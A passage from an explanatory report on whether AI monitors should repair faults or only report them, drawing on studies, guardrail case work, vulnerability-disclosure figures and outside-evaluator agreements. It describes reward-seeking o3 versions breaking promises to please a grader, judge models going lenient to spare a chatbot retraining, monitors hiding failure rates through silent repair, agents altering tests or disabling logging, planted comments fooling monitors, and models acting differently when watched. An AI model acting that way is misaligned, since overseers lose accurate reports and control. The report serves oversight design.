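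Across the five models, this method reduced the average share of correct programs rejected from 54.8% to 16.3%, from 69.0% to 28.9% and from 51.0% to 24.0% on the three sets. The share of faulty programs accepted rose slightly in most cases. The method would probably help less in everyday work, because the tests included the ones that came with the programs. A developer who already has good tests can run them on the original program and doesn't need the model's verdict or its fix.

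The method is more valuable when the checker has to write the test itself, because a failing test shows that a fault is real and an explanation can't. *Active-SWE* (2026), a benchmark for agents that look for bugs nobody has reported, counts a bug only if a test fails on the original code and passes after the agent's fix. A report-only monitor can write this kind of test too, so the benefit doesn't depend on letting the monitor change the product.

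Tests can also mislead, since a monitor might write one for a requirement that doesn't exist and then "fix" the code to meet it. To address this, *PROBE* (2026) instructs the model that confirms bugs to check that the faulty code can be reached and that its behaviour is really wrong, even when there is a working demonstration. The model must not dismiss a bug just because it couldn't build a demonstration, but it must give such a bug low confidence.

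False alarms do more damage when a monitor acts on them, because a needless repair can break working code. *SecReason* (2026) tested this on 15 programming tasks that had no security holes, using a deliberately faulty set of warning rules. Repairing the finished code in response to the warnings broke some programs. In SecReason's own system, the model receives each warning while it is still writing and can compare it with its plan. The model was a useful check on the monitor. It openly rejected 45% of the false warnings, and in another 38% of cases it accepted the warning but checked the suggested fix before using it.

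*Rethinking Verification in Agent Harnesses* (2026) describes the same division of work. Asking a coding agent to recheck its own finished work improved accuracy only a little for the extra cost. An independent reviewer did better, particularly when it saw the code changes instead of the agent's full history of actions. In one task, the agent's program passed the agent's own checks, but the reviewer reported a discrepancy in the program's number formatting. The agent confirmed the problem by reproducing it, then repaired it, and the program passed the outside test. Because the agent made the repair, the reviewer never had to judge a repair of its own.

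Review agents that only comment can find many bugs. In *(When) Should a Software Factory be Lights-off?* (2026), the best agent's top five comments caught 79.6% of the bugs that people found before a change entered the product and 64.2% of those they found afterwards. The study did not compare these agents with agents that also made repairs, so it cannot show whether repair would have raised those figures.

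### Pressure not to report

Telling a monitor the consequences of its verdict can also make it more lenient. *Context Over Content* (2026) tested three judge models on chatbot answers, some of them unsafe. When told that a bad verdict could lead to the chatbot being retrained or decommissioned, the judges tended to find fewer answers unsafe. In 58 of 72 comparisons, their verdicts became more lenient or did not change.

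The judges had nothing to gain from leniency, so their behavior is closer to the loyalty that Moore and colleagues found in auditors than to bias caused by a fee. One explanation is that training models to be helpful makes them avoid conflict. Whatever the cause, the remedy is easy, because a monitor can judge a patch without being told what will happen to the agent that wrote it.

Rewards in training may do more than make silence a habit. A model might learn to work out what earns high scores from its grader, the automated process that rates its outputs, and keep doing this in new situations. *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues, 2026) looked for this in versions of OpenAI's o3 from different stages of one training run, which used reinforcement learning (training by scores) and no safety training.

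A model that wants to please its grader and one that wants to do its job behave alike whenever the grader rewards good work, so observing the model's ordinary work would not have distinguished them. The researchers therefore trained two copies of each version on thousands of invented documents, such as memos and news articles. In one copy's documents, the grader rewarded finishing the task at all costs and OpenAI's leaders preferred honesty. The other copy's documents reversed these preferences. Each copy then had to choose between keeping a promise to a supervisor and breaking it to finish a coding task.

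| Version of o3 | Broke the promise when the grader was said to reward finishing | Broke it when the grader was said to reward honesty | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Early in training | 40% | 24% | 16 points |
| Late in training | 87% | 9% | 78 points |

In both conditions, the documents also described what OpenAI's leaders wanted, and the late version mostly sided with the grader against them. The researchers found a similar trend in harmless coding style choices. Averaged over 14 coding tests, the models became more likely to follow the grader as training went on, while their choices between other authorities, such as users and OpenAI's leaders, changed much less.

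The strength of the trend varied between tests, and the documents may have affected the models in unintended ways. In the early version, both sets of documents made broken promises much rarer, probably because all of them drew attention to honesty. The model also lacked the safety training that developers normally add. Højmark and colleagues doubt that such training would reliably remove the tendency, because a model that correctly predicts what its grader will reward will score well in safety training too.

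None of these models was working as a monitor, but the finding makes one risk more credible. A developer might instruct a monitor to report every fault while training it with a grader that rewards smooth delivery. Højmark's results suggest that enough of this training could lead the monitor to follow the grader instead of the instruction. The late version was also very honest when it believed that the grader rewarded honesty, so a developer who rewards accurate reports may get more of them. But the developer can't assume that the monitor will keep reporting accurately when it believes nobody is grading.

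The monitored system can learn from the same process, and training a model against a monitor's flags can make the model's failures harder to see.

Researchers could adapt the method to monitors. They could train one copy of a repairing monitor on documents claiming that its grader rewards uninterrupted delivery while the developer wants full reports, and another copy on documents claiming the reverse. Both copies would then repair the same faulty patches. If the first copy fixed as many faults as the second but reported fewer, the monitor would be finding the faults and choosing which ones to report to suit the grader.

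## Measured results of AI systems that check and rewrite

RAIL Guard, the scoring and rewriting loop introduced earlier, performs all the steps that the experiments above tested separately. Verma and colleagues measured how many answers it repaired, and their figures also show how much of the original failure rate it can hide.

### How RAIL Guard decides that an answer is fixed

RAIL Guard scores answers from 0 to 10 on eight qualities: fairness, safety, reliability, transparency, privacy, accountability, inclusivity and impact on the user. Its fast mode uses small classifiers and fixed checks, while its slower mode uses a language model that also explains each score and suggests improvements. An answer with an overall score below 7 goes through up to three rounds of rewriting.

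The researchers gave 1,200 prompts on subjects such as law, healthcare and programming to GPT-5.2, GPT-5.3, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 2.5 Flash. They excluded empty and cut-off replies, which left 4,276 answers. Of these, 426 (10.0%) scored below 7. The researchers tried to fix all 426 in three ways:

- **Block-and-retry** discarded the answer and asked for another, without explaining what was wrong.
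- **Self-repair** gave the original model the scores and comments and asked it to revise its answer.
- **Safety-model repair** gave the same kind of feedback to a separate model tuned for safety, which rewrote the answer.

GPT-5.2 then rated the usefulness of the results from 1 to 5. The original 426 answers averaged 4.70.

| Method | Reached the pass mark | Still below it | Average final score | Usefulness |
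|---|---|---|---|---|
| Block-and-retry | 49.1% | 217 | 6.72 | 4.74 |
| Self-repair | 60.3% | 169 | 6.71 | 4.78 |
| Safety-model repair | 96.9% | 13 | 7.24 | 3.65 |

Verma and colleagues stress the gap between 49.1% for block-and-retry and 96.9% for rewriting by the safety model, but those two methods differ in both the feedback and the model that writes the new answer. Self-repair, which adds only the feedback, beat block-and-retry by 11 points. Most of the 48-point gap therefore appeared only when the safety model wrote the new answer, and usefulness fell by 22% at the same step. A rewriter can make an answer safer by removing specific advice, which may be why some answers passed.

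### What a reader of the final answers would see

If the company released every answer after repair by the safety model, RAIL Guard would still score about 13 of the 4,276 (0.3%) as failures. Users could not tell from the released answers that 10% had failed at first.

Repair would also make it hard to compare the underlying models. Before repair, Claude Sonnet 4.6 failed on 11.0% of its answers and Gemini 2.5 Flash on 5.4%. If repair worked equally well for both, the number of failures per 1,000 answers would fall from 110 to about three for Claude and from 54 to about two for Gemini.

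RAIL Guard logs its rounds, so a company that uses it can recover the scores from before repair. Verma and colleagues published both the initial 10.0% and the results after repair, but a company that wanted to look good could keep the same log and publish only the 0.3%.

Even the 0.3% depends on RAIL Guard's own scoring, which is used both to guide the rewrite and to judge whether it worked. This isn't self-attribution bias, because a separate model does the writing, but a rewriter given the reasons an answer lost marks can still learn to raise the score without fixing the fault. For example, if an answer lost marks for not being open about its limitations, adding a standard disclaimer might raise its score even though the answer is still wrong.

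The repaired answers passed by a small margin, averaging 7.24 compared with 7.45 for all the original answers. The scoring system's two modes agreed only moderately, with a correlation of 0.456, so one mode's scores account for about a fifth of the variation in the other's. An answer that barely passes in one mode could easily fail in the other. Verma and colleagues recommend a study comparing the scores with experts' judgements. If experts rejected a tenth of the 413 answers that passed after repair, the number of failures would rise from 13 to about 54, or 1.3%. Experts might also find faults in the 3,850 answers that RAIL Guard passed the first time.

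The overall score can hide a decline in one quality. Before repair, only 10% of answers failed overall, but 93% failed on accountability, which requires an answer to name its sources, disclose that an AI wrote it and give the reader something to check. Accountability scores fell further after repair, so an answer could pass as repaired while becoming harder to check. Verma and colleagues conclude that rewriting can't fix accountability and that developers need to change the system that produces the answers.

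In 21 of the 169 cases where self-repair failed to reach the pass mark, the new answer was worse than the original.

### Repairing actions before they happen

Verma and colleagues also tested RAIL Guard on tool-using agents that could, for example, send email, move money or change files. They ran the four models through 400 scenarios under each of several conditions. They judged RAIL Guard's success against safety labels that three people had agreed on, rather than by its own score.

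| Condition | Unsafe actions | Approximate number in 1,600 runs |
|---|---|---|
| No monitor | 10.6% | 170 |
| Check each action first | 7.7% | 123 |
| Check first, and let the agent revise a blocked plan | 7.1% | 114 |

Checking alone significantly reduced unsafe actions. Adding repair prevented about ten more, a difference that could easily be due to chance (*p* = 0.614). With GPT-5.3, unsafe actions were slightly more common when the agent could revise its plan.

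The agents revised a plan only 31 times in 1,600 runs, so repair had little chance to help. None of the revisions led to a different unsafe action, which is encouraging, but the sample is small. There was also little lost work for repair to recover, since agents completed about 71% of their tasks with or without it.

The result looks much better for written answers than for actions, but the tests also differed in how success was measured and which model made the revisions. RAIL Guard's own score determined success for answers, which another model rewrote. In the test of actions, people supplied the labels and the agent revised its own plan. The small gain for actions therefore doesn't show that the large gain for answers was false, but it is a reason to measure both independently.

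The researchers work at Responsible AI Labs, which develops RAIL Guard, so they have an interest in its success. They have published their prompts and scores, which lets others repeat the analysis.

### Separating the monitor from the intervenor

In TRAC, the system that Alamdari and colleagues built, the part that changes an agent's behaviour does not decide whether the agent broke a rule. Take the rule that an agent may not process a payment above $10,000 without a person's approval. TRAC divides the work among four components:

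1. The labeler, which can be a language model, reads each step and records simple facts, such as "payment above $10,000" or "a person approved it".
2. The monitor, an ordinary program, applies the written rule to those facts and returns a verdict.
3. The predictor samples several ways the agent might continue and estimates the chance that it will break a rule within the next few steps.
4. The intervenor acts if that chance is too high, by changing the agent's instructions or replacing its output.

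A program that applies a fixed rule cannot be biased toward a repair. The labeler can still misread a step, and its accuracy ranged from about 77% in a simulated delivery business to 99% in simulated cooking and science tasks. But it answers only narrow factual questions and does not judge whether a repair was good. This division of labor also improved checking, as small language models that only supplied the facts to TRAC found violations better than much larger models that judged the whole record themselves.

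The researchers tested the interventions by counting violations with programs that read the true state of each simulated world. For every combination of model and environment, at least one of the three types of intervention reduced violations without significantly reducing the agents' performance. Taking the best type for each combination makes the benefit look somewhat larger and more reliable than it would be for a developer who has to choose one in advance. Still, these counts are stronger evidence that the repairs worked than higher scores from the monitor that ordered them would be.

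Separating the components does not by itself preserve a record of how often the agent fails without intervention. In the published algorithm, the replacement overwrites the agent's proposed output before TRAC records the step. The log can therefore contain a compliant payment but not the forbidden one the agent first proposed. Alamdari and colleagues could measure the improvement because they also ran the agents without interventions. A company using TRAC would need to save the proposed outputs or do similar test runs without interventions.

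The method also needs rules that someone can write as a pattern of events, so it suits a rule like "get approval before paying" much better than one like "write a secure patch".

### Catching what a guardrail misses

Somebody also has to look for the faults a monitor lets through. *Yesterday's Shield, Today's Spear* (Ming, Chen and colleagues, 2026) describes how the Chinese security company Sangfor does this for a guardrail it sells, a small model that labels conversations with a customer's chatbot as harmful or harmless. The guardrail can block conversations but does not rewrite them.

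Customers report some of the conversations that the guardrail misses. A bank, for example, might notice requests for help with gambling that got through. Sangfor's security team also looks for new jailbreaks (prompts that disguise a harmful request) in its own attack exercises, research papers and security forums.

For each conversation in the live traffic behind the guardrail, an automatic search measures the distance in meaning to the ten nearest training examples. It keeps any conversation that is further from them than 99% of the training examples are from their own neighbours. When at least 30 of these unusual conversations form a cluster, people decide whether the cluster is a new kind of harm, a harmless change or noise.

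Once the team confirms a failure, other models generate about 4,000 harmful and harmless examples of it, and Sangfor trains a new version of the guardrail. The table shows results for two of the threats on test sets drawn mostly from real traffic.

| Threat | Version | Harmful requests caught | Harmless requests wrongly blocked |
|---|---|---|---|
| Help with gambling | Original | 42.6% | 17.8% |
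| Help with gambling | Retrained | 98.9% | 1.5% |
| Role-play jailbreaks | Original | 97.4% | 66.9% |
| Role-play jailbreaks | Retrained | 97.7% | 1.7% |

The original guardrail let through too many gambling requests and blocked far too much role-play. Its own verdicts would not have revealed either problem, because it had classified the gambling requests it missed as harmless and the role-play it wrongly blocked as harmful.

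Sangfor uses the deployed guardrail to choose training data for its successor. The guardrail judges each new example eight times, and the system keeps every example that the guardrail gets wrong even once or is unsure about. Other models write and check the correct labels, so the guardrail helps find its own weaknesses but does not certify its own answers. A new version goes into use only if it scores well on the new threat and loses little performance on the old ones.

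From April to June 2026, the system dealt with 14 of 15 new threats. Each round took 16 to 24 hours, including about two hours of people's time, compared with 40 to 90 hours for the old manual process. The remaining threat, an attack in a language with little training data, went to the security team after the system failed twice. Ming and colleagues kept the step in which people confirm each failure because it makes the training process harder for an attacker to poison.

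Several of the researchers work at Sangfor, and the figures describe threats the company already knew about. The search is better at finding new kinds of failure than at counting all failures. It leaves out missed requests that resemble the training data or belong to clusters of fewer than 30. To estimate the guardrail's overall miss rate, Sangfor would have to check a random sample of the traffic the guardrail let through.

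### Coding agents that review and fix

Commercial coding tools now find security flaws and write the fixes. Claude Code Security, which Anthropic released as a limited preview in February 2026, scans a company's code and suggests patches for its developers to review, according to ThaiCERT's *Anthropic Launches “Claude Code Security”* (2026). Anthropic's *Claude Security* likewise describes an agent that proposes changes for people to review instead of making them itself.

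When an AI system repairs code, the proposed change usually shows the old code beside the new, and version-control software keeps both after a developer accepts it. An engineer can therefore recover the original flaw, which is harder when a monitor rewrites a chatbot's answer before anyone sees it.

This record has gaps, though. If an agent corrects its faulty code before saving it, version control never receives the faulty version. A note such as "tidy up search function" may also omit that the change closed a security hole. To count these failures, a developer needs to keep the agent's drafts and the reviewer's findings as well as the accepted code.

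Human approval can also become a formality. CyberScoop reports that one aim of Anthropic's built-in scanner is to reduce much of a security review to a few clicks. A developer who approves dozens of changes a day may check that each fix works without asking why the agent keeps making the same mistake.

Companies that publish how many flaws they repair still have to explain what the counts mean. CyberScoop reported that Mozilla found and fixed 271 vulnerabilities in version 150 of its Firefox browser while testing Anthropic's Mythos Preview model, more than ten times as many as an earlier model had found in version 148. The increase probably came from a better checker finding flaws that had been there for years, since Firefox almost certainly did not become ten times less secure in two versions.

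### The backlog of reported flaws

Mozilla could fix what it found because it controls Firefox. If a monitor can only report problems, someone else has to fix them, and that person may not have time.

Anthropic's Project Glasswing, which began in April 2026, is a large example. Partner organisations use Anthropic's models to find security flaws. Anthropic also scans open-source software itself and reports the flaws it finds to each project's maintainers, who decide which changes to accept.

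Patrick Garrity of the security firm VulnCheck reviewed Anthropic's public ledger of these findings as of 2 November and counted 217 flaws marked fixed and 4,866 more that Anthropic had reported to maintainers (Poireault, 2026, *Anthropic's Glasswing Finds Many Security Flaws Yet Delivers Few Fixes*). By this count, maintainers had fixed about 4% of the flaws reported to them. VulnCheck's *After 7-months, Glasswing Overwelms Maintainers with Underwhelming Findings* (2026) adds that the ledger had gained 4,613 entries but only 15 fixes since early September.

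The ledger seems to undercount repairs. Anthropic's dashboard for the same date lists 629 patched flaws out of 5,087 reported, or 12% (Anthropic, 2026). Cornelißen (2026) explains in *Glasswing* that Anthropic's larger count of patched flaws includes every flaw for which maintainers have released a fix, even if they never replied to the report. He also notes that VulnCheck sells data on vulnerabilities and used its review to advertise its products.

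Anthropic's count shows that patches are increasing, but by less than reports of flaws. *Anthropic's coordinated vulnerability disclosure dashboard* (Coopersmith, 2026) listed 97 patches for 1,596 reported flaws in May. By November, the share patched had doubled from 6% to 12%, while the number of unpatched flaws had tripled from about 1,500 to almost 4,500. Many of the reports were recent, so maintainers had had little time to act on them.

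Far more security issues were fixed where Anthropic controlled the code. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Says It Fixed More Than 18,000 Internal Security Issues* (2026) reports the company's statement that it had fixed that many in its own systems. The comparison doesn't isolate the effect of letting the finder make repairs, because Anthropic has far more staff than most open-source projects and its internal issues may have been easier to fix. But it suggests that the number of fixes can depend heavily on whether the organisation that finds a flaw also has the authority and staff to fix it.

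Letting the models change the code would not remove the whole backlog, because much of the delay comes before anyone writes a fix. The models had flagged 37,966 possible flaws by November, and outside security firms had reviewed 6,376 of them. Anthropic calls this human review the step that limits how fast flaws are reported. A monitor that repairs code would need a similar check, or it would edit code that had nothing wrong with it.

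According to VulnCheck, the project behind curl, a widely used program for transferring data, rejected 19 of 34 published reports from Anthropic as not being vulnerabilities, confirmed six as low severity and had yet to assess nine. An agent with permission to fix all 34 would have made at least 19 changes for security flaws that did not exist. The security firms, by contrast, had confirmed 94% of the findings they reviewed. One possible reason for the difference is that Anthropic also sends reports without this outside review. *Anthropic Fast-Tracks AI Bug Reports to OSS Maintainers* (Kovacs, 2026) describes a scanner that does so for projects that ask for it.

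Exaggerated warnings waste maintainers' time too. In September, *The Anthropic Glasswing Receipts Are Starting to Trickle In* (Garrity, 2026) compared severity ratings for findings that both Claude and the maintainers had assessed. Claude rated 91.5% of the findings high or critical, while the maintainers rated 51.3% that way. A maintainer who can't rely on the ratings has to investigate more reports to find the urgent ones.

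Better reports might therefore reduce the backlog without giving the monitor permission to make repairs. Cornelißen runs a much smaller AI search for flaws in open-source software, which checks each finding and attaches evidence that a maintainer can follow. It has reported 120 flaws in 15 projects, and he says maintainers have fixed 80% of them. He is describing his own project, and maintainers can handle 120 reports much more easily than 5,000. Still, the result shows that a report-only system can get most of its findings fixed if it checks them first and sends few enough reports.

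## Arrangements that let a monitor repair and still report

A developer can forbid a monitor to repair anything, let it repair whatever it finds, or let it repair under conditions.

### The case for each position

The case for report-only monitors is strongest where people need to know how often a system fails, because every fault the monitor finds goes to a person and the monitor never has to judge its own repair. A report-only monitor also does less damage when someone deceives it. Monitors read the same untrusted code as coding agents, so an attacker could plant comments for them like those Khullar and colleagues used. A report-only monitor fooled by such a comment returns a wrong verdict, while a monitor with permission to edit might write the security hole itself.

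The Counter Extremism Project (2021) made a similar argument about organisations while the EU was drafting its Digital Services Act. It wanted the law to separate auditing from consulting, so that auditors would not give platforms good results to protect their consulting contracts. Among AI developers, Anthropic designed Claude Security to propose changes and let people decide whether to make them.

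Supporters of free repair can argue that faults do harm while reports wait for engineers. If a monitor confirms 60 faults a day and engineers can fix 40, then after 30 working days 600 faults are waiting, each either holding up a feature or live in the product. The monitor could repair a fault it has just traced, while an engineer who opens the report a month later has to trace it again. Some agents move money or delete files, and a person may not have time to stop them. Free repair also avoids the conflict that Lennox and Wu found in China, where auditors corrected fewer errors once they had to publish weaknesses.

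Verma and colleagues come closest to this view, since they present rewriting as better than blocking. But they also keep a log and accept that rewriting can't fix an answer's accountability.

The third position is that most of the harm comes from practices that often accompany repair, such as overwriting the original or letting the repairer approve its own fix. A developer can stop those practices and still allow repairs. For example, ICAEW's code lets auditors propose adjusting entries but bars them from keeping a public-interest client's books. Alamdari and colleagues take a similar approach with AI agents by separating the program that judges from the component that intervenes.

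### Save the original before any edit

Under the first condition, software saves the original output and the monitor's verdict before the monitor can change anything. The FRC's rule that auditors record every error, corrected or not, serves the same purpose. Nobody can calculate the base failure rate without such a record, and the published version of TRAC lacks one.

The monitor should not be able to alter the record later. US audit rules let auditors add to their working papers after a deadline, but not delete from them.

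METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, kept this kind of record of its own work. METR (2026) reviewed part of an Anthropic report which argued that its models were very unlikely to cause a catastrophe by automating research. METR agreed with the conclusion because of other evidence, but found the report's own evidence inadequate. Anthropic's summary of a staff survey also counted a missing answer as a negative one. METR expected Anthropic to revise the report and wrote an updated review to match. It published both reviews and recommended the original, so readers can see what was wrong with the report before any corrections.

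Originals can contain customers' data or dangerous instructions, so a developer may have to restrict access to them and delete them after a time. The developer can keep the verdict and the type of fault for longer, which is enough to track the failure rate.

### Have another model check the repair

US audit rules also require a partner from outside the audit team to review the team's main judgements before the firm publishes its opinion. This reviewer may not make decisions for the team. The model that checks a monitor's repair should have a similar limit. It can approve the repair, block it or send it back, but if it rewrites the patch, someone has to check that rewrite too.

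Checking with a different model takes more resources than checking in a new conversation, but it is a better safeguard because it also guards against self-preference. Either option adds little work, because the checker reads only what the monitor changed. If the monitor repairs 60 of 1,000 patches, the check adds about 6% to the number of patches models read.

The developer can learn more by mixing the repaired patches with patches that the monitor passed unchanged, without telling the checker which are which. If the checker rejects 2% of the unchanged patches and 15% of the repaired ones, the monitor probably approves its own repairs too easily.

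### List the faults a monitor may fix

The US and EU bans specify which services auditors may not sell. For a monitor, a list of permitted repairs is safer, because nobody can foresee every bad repair. A repair could go on the list if a program can test it, the change is small and an engineer can easily undo it. Fixing the unsafe search box qualifies, because a program can enter an attacker's command and check whether any records come back. Rewriting medical advice to sound more cautious does not qualify, because whether the new version is better is a matter of judgement. The list guards against needless rewrites and repairs that nobody can verify.

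A monitor should report some faults to a person however easy they are to fix. US auditors must tell a company's managers about evidence of fraud even when the sum is trivial, and tell the audit committee if senior managers took part. Similarly, a monitor should report a patch in which the coding agent turns off logging or changes a test so that its faulty code passes. The monitor could delete the offending line in seconds, but the same agent will write the next patch, so engineers need to know what it tried to do.

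A list of fault categories tempts the monitor to stretch them, much as managers prefer to classify an accounting error as minor. Somebody therefore has to read a sample of the repairs and check that the monitor classified the faults correctly.

### Score reports separately from results

In the earlier reward example, silent repair earned the most, and large fines for false alarms made an unsure monitor keep quiet. A developer can avoid both problems by scoring the report on its own. Before editing anything, the monitor states the probability *p* that the original is faulty. People later check a random sample of originals, and the monitor receives a penalty of

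(*p* − *y*)²,

where *y* is 1 if the original was faulty and 0 if it was sound. If the monitor really believes that the chance of a fault is *q*, it expects a penalty of

*q* × (1 − *p*)² + (1 − *q*) × *p*²,

which is smallest when *p* equals *q*. Take a patch that the monitor thinks is 60% likely to contain a security hole.

| Probability the monitor states | Expected penalty |
|---|---|
| 0% | 0.60 |
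| 60% | 0.24 |
| 100% | 0.40 |

The monitor does best by stating the probability it believes, even when it is unsure. Statisticians call a penalty with this property a proper scoring rule. The penalty works only if the monitor's score for the final output does not depend on the stated probability. Otherwise, the monitor could again gain by understating the risk.

Auditing similarly bans contingent fees, so that an auditor can't earn more when a result pleases the client. But separate scoring would not make a monitor honest in every case. The late version of o3 that Højmark and colleagues tested did whatever it believed its grader rewarded. A monitor that could predict which outputs people would check might be accurate only about those, so the sample they check has to be unpredictable.

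### Run some work without repairs

Saved originals show what an agent first proposed, but not what would have happened without the repair. After a repair, the agent builds its next patch on corrected code. Left alone, it might have added more unsafe patches on top of the first, or noticed the mistake itself. To find out, a developer can copy a random sample of tasks into a test environment that no customer uses and run the agent there without repairs. Alamdari and colleagues measured the benefit of their interventions this way.

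If engineers check 1,000 of these tasks by hand and find 40 failures, the base failure rate is probably between 2.8% and 5.2%. A monthly test of this size would almost certainly detect a rise from 4% to 8%, but could easily miss a rise to 5%.

Auditing has no exact equivalent, because companies don't deliberately publish uncorrected accounts. The closest practice is the opinion US auditors give on a company's internal controls, which also guards against the risk that a system works only because someone keeps correcting it.

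The test copy has to look like the real product. Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) cites earlier work with OpenAI showing that models behave differently when they are aware of being evaluated or overseen. An agent that recognised the test copy might work more carefully there, so the developer would underestimate the base failure rate.

### Waiting periods

Professional standards presume that internal auditors are not objective about an activity they were responsible for in the past year. Similarly, OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* lists "cool off periods" among its protocols for outside evaluators. A waiting period guards against bias in self-review because people move to other work and become less attached to what they did before.

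Time alone does not change a model, so a monitor that waits a year will judge its repair much as it would in a new conversation a minute later. Rather than require a wait, the developer should restrict whatever carries the earlier work forward, such as the conversation, saved notes or further training. For example, if a developer trains a monitor on its own past repairs to a payment system, another model should check the monitor's verdicts on that system.

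A delay can still help if new evidence arrives in the meantime, so a developer might hold a non-urgent repair until a slow set of tests has finished. Ordinary waiting periods also make sense for people. For example, an engineer who wrote the monitor's repair rules last month should not certify that they work.

### Estimating the failure rate with two monitors

Developers can estimate the base failure rate without checking every output by hand if two monitors read the same raw outputs. Ecologists estimate the number of fish in a lake in a similar way, by catching and marking some, returning them, and later seeing what share of a second catch has marks.

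Suppose an agent writes 10,000 patches. One monitor finds 300 real failures, another finds 200, and 150 of these are the same. The second monitor therefore found half of the first monitor's 300. If it also finds half of all failures, its 200 are half of the total, which must be 400. In general,

total failures ≈ *n*₁ × *n*₂ ÷ *m*,

where *n*₁ and *n*₂ are the numbers each monitor found and *m* is the number both found. Here that gives 300 × 200 ÷ 150 = 400, or a base failure rate of 4%. Together the monitors found 350 different failures, so they both missed about 50.

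Both monitors must read the patches before any repair, and neither should see the other's verdicts. If the second monitor read the patches after the first had fixed them, the two would share almost no findings and the formula would be useless. Someone also has to remove false alarms. If each monitor reported 50 nonexistent faults, with no overlap between the two sets, the estimate would rise to 350 × 250 ÷ 150, or about 583.

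The formula assumes that the failures one monitor finds are no easier than the rest for the other to find. Two language models with similar training are likely to break this assumption, because both will catch the obvious faults and miss the subtle ones. Suppose the agent wrote 600 faulty patches. Independent monitors that found 300 and 200 of them would have about 100 in common, and the formula would correctly give 600. If both monitors favour obvious faults, they might have 150 in common, and the estimate would fall to 400. The estimate is too low because the larger overlap makes each monitor look more thorough than it is.

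Chance matters much less. With these numbers it would usually move the estimate by no more than about 23 in either direction, so a developer could be confident in a precise figure that was wrong by 200.

Engineers can expose the error by checking some of the 9,650 patches that neither monitor flagged. If they check 1,000 at random, they should find about five faulty ones if the true total is 400, and about 26 if it is 600. A developer can also reduce the problem by pairing a language model with a very different checker, such as a program that traces where user input travels through the code. But if each checker specialises in faults that the other misses, the overlap shrinks and the estimate becomes too high.

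### Independence rules in AI law

Existing laws on independent checks of AI and online platforms govern organisations, not models. The independence rules below don't stop a developer from letting one model find a fault, rewrite the output and approve the result in a single conversation.

Article 37 of the EU's Digital Services Act makes very large online platforms and search engines pay for an independent audit every year. According to the text on Prighter's *Chapter 3 (Art. 11 — 48)*, the auditor must have no conflicts of interest and must not have sold the platform non-audit services "related to the matters audited" in the previous 12 months. It must also commit not to sell them for 12 months afterwards, and its fee may not depend on the audit's result. The commitment about later sales addresses the worry that auditors go easy on a client to win future work.

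This ban is narrower than the US one, which covers eight kinds of service whether or not they relate to a particular question in the audit. The experiment by Gramling and colleagues gives the narrow version some support, since internal auditors were more lenient only about flaws directly related to their own advice. But a platform can still buy unrelated consulting from its auditor, which leaves the auditor with fees to protect.

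The EU's AI Act is stricter. Article 31 covers notified bodies, the organisations that governments authorise to assess high-risk AI systems. According to Securiti's *Article 31*, a notified body's senior managers and assessors may not take part in designing, developing, marketing or using such systems. The article also bars any activity that might conflict with their independence of judgement, particularly consultancy, according to the text on the law firm Mishcon de Reya's website. A notified body therefore can't repair a high-risk system and then certify it. However, the Act lets the providers of many high-risk systems do the assessment themselves, and these providers can repair the systems they assess.

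Illinois's SB 315 will require large developers of frontier models, the most advanced AI models, to undergo annual independent audits from 2028. It is the first US state law to require such audits, according to the law firm Morrison Foerster in *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (2026).

### Outside evaluators at Anthropic and OpenAI

AI companies have also begun to give embedded evaluators, who work for outside organisations, access to their internal systems. These evaluators mostly report problems rather than repair them, so the main dispute is over what they may see and publish.

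Earlier agreements gave the companies a lot of control. In June 2026, METR (2026) evaluated OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol under a confidentiality agreement, and OpenAI's communications and legal team had to approve the published results. Anthropic could veto or redact METR's review of its August risk report. *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026) states that Anthropic redacted nothing and that the reviewers did not change their conclusions.

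In October, Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced that a team from METR would have "employee-like access". EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026) reports that Anthropic can no longer veto METR's findings. Anthropic can still remove sensitive information in categories defined in advance, and it decides what falls into them.

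METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) shows how much this power can matter. METR was free to publish its main conclusions about risk, but Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative, with the stated aim of keeping confidential information from other AI developers. METR had the right to tell readers about the redactions and whether its findings depended on them. Readers therefore know that evidence is missing, as they would from a log that counted repairs without showing the originals, but they can't check the conclusions themselves.

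In November, OpenAI announced agreements on different terms with Apollo Research, Goodfire, METR and Transluce. Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* explains that OpenAI approves the staff Transluce sends, can request redactions, and does not let Transluce publish results about models that only OpenAI uses. An oversight committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board will receive the complete findings. Transluce can also tell the public which requests for access OpenAI refused.

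Apollo may publish what employees tell it only if OpenAI formally confirms the information or Apollo can establish it independently. If OpenAI declines to confirm something, Apollo can say so. *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes Apollo's explanation that OpenAI may not ask for a redaction just because a finding is unfavourable.

Critics think these terms fall short of the "employee-like access" that OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, promised in September. In NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026), Sydney Von Arx, founder of the AI safety group Nightingale, says that only two of the four seem able to talk to employees and that none can read the company's internal messages. OpenAI replied that no standards yet exist for such evaluations and that it expects to deepen the relationships. By early December,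 Apollo said OpenAI had narrowed its four-month pilot, according to EconoTimes' *Apollo Says OpenAI Limited Access During AI Safety Pilot* (2026). The limits might leave Apollo unable to tell whether the models can act against users or whether safeguards would catch them.

METR's agreement with OpenAI comes closest to having a second monitor read the same raw outputs. METR will look for misaligned behaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run, including failures that OpenAI's own monitors may have missed. It will have access to outputs from the run and to the monitors' records. If METR and the monitors each searched the same sample and people confirmed the failures each found, the overlap could be used to estimate the total number of failures.

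Goodfire's role is more like a repairing monitor's. It will study the inner workings of OpenAI's models to monitor training runs and help debug them, and its main audience is OpenAI's own researchers. Mowshowitz thinks this looks a lot like contract work. OpenAI may get better models from it, but a rule like Article 37's would require Goodfire to wait a year before auditing training runs it had helped debug.

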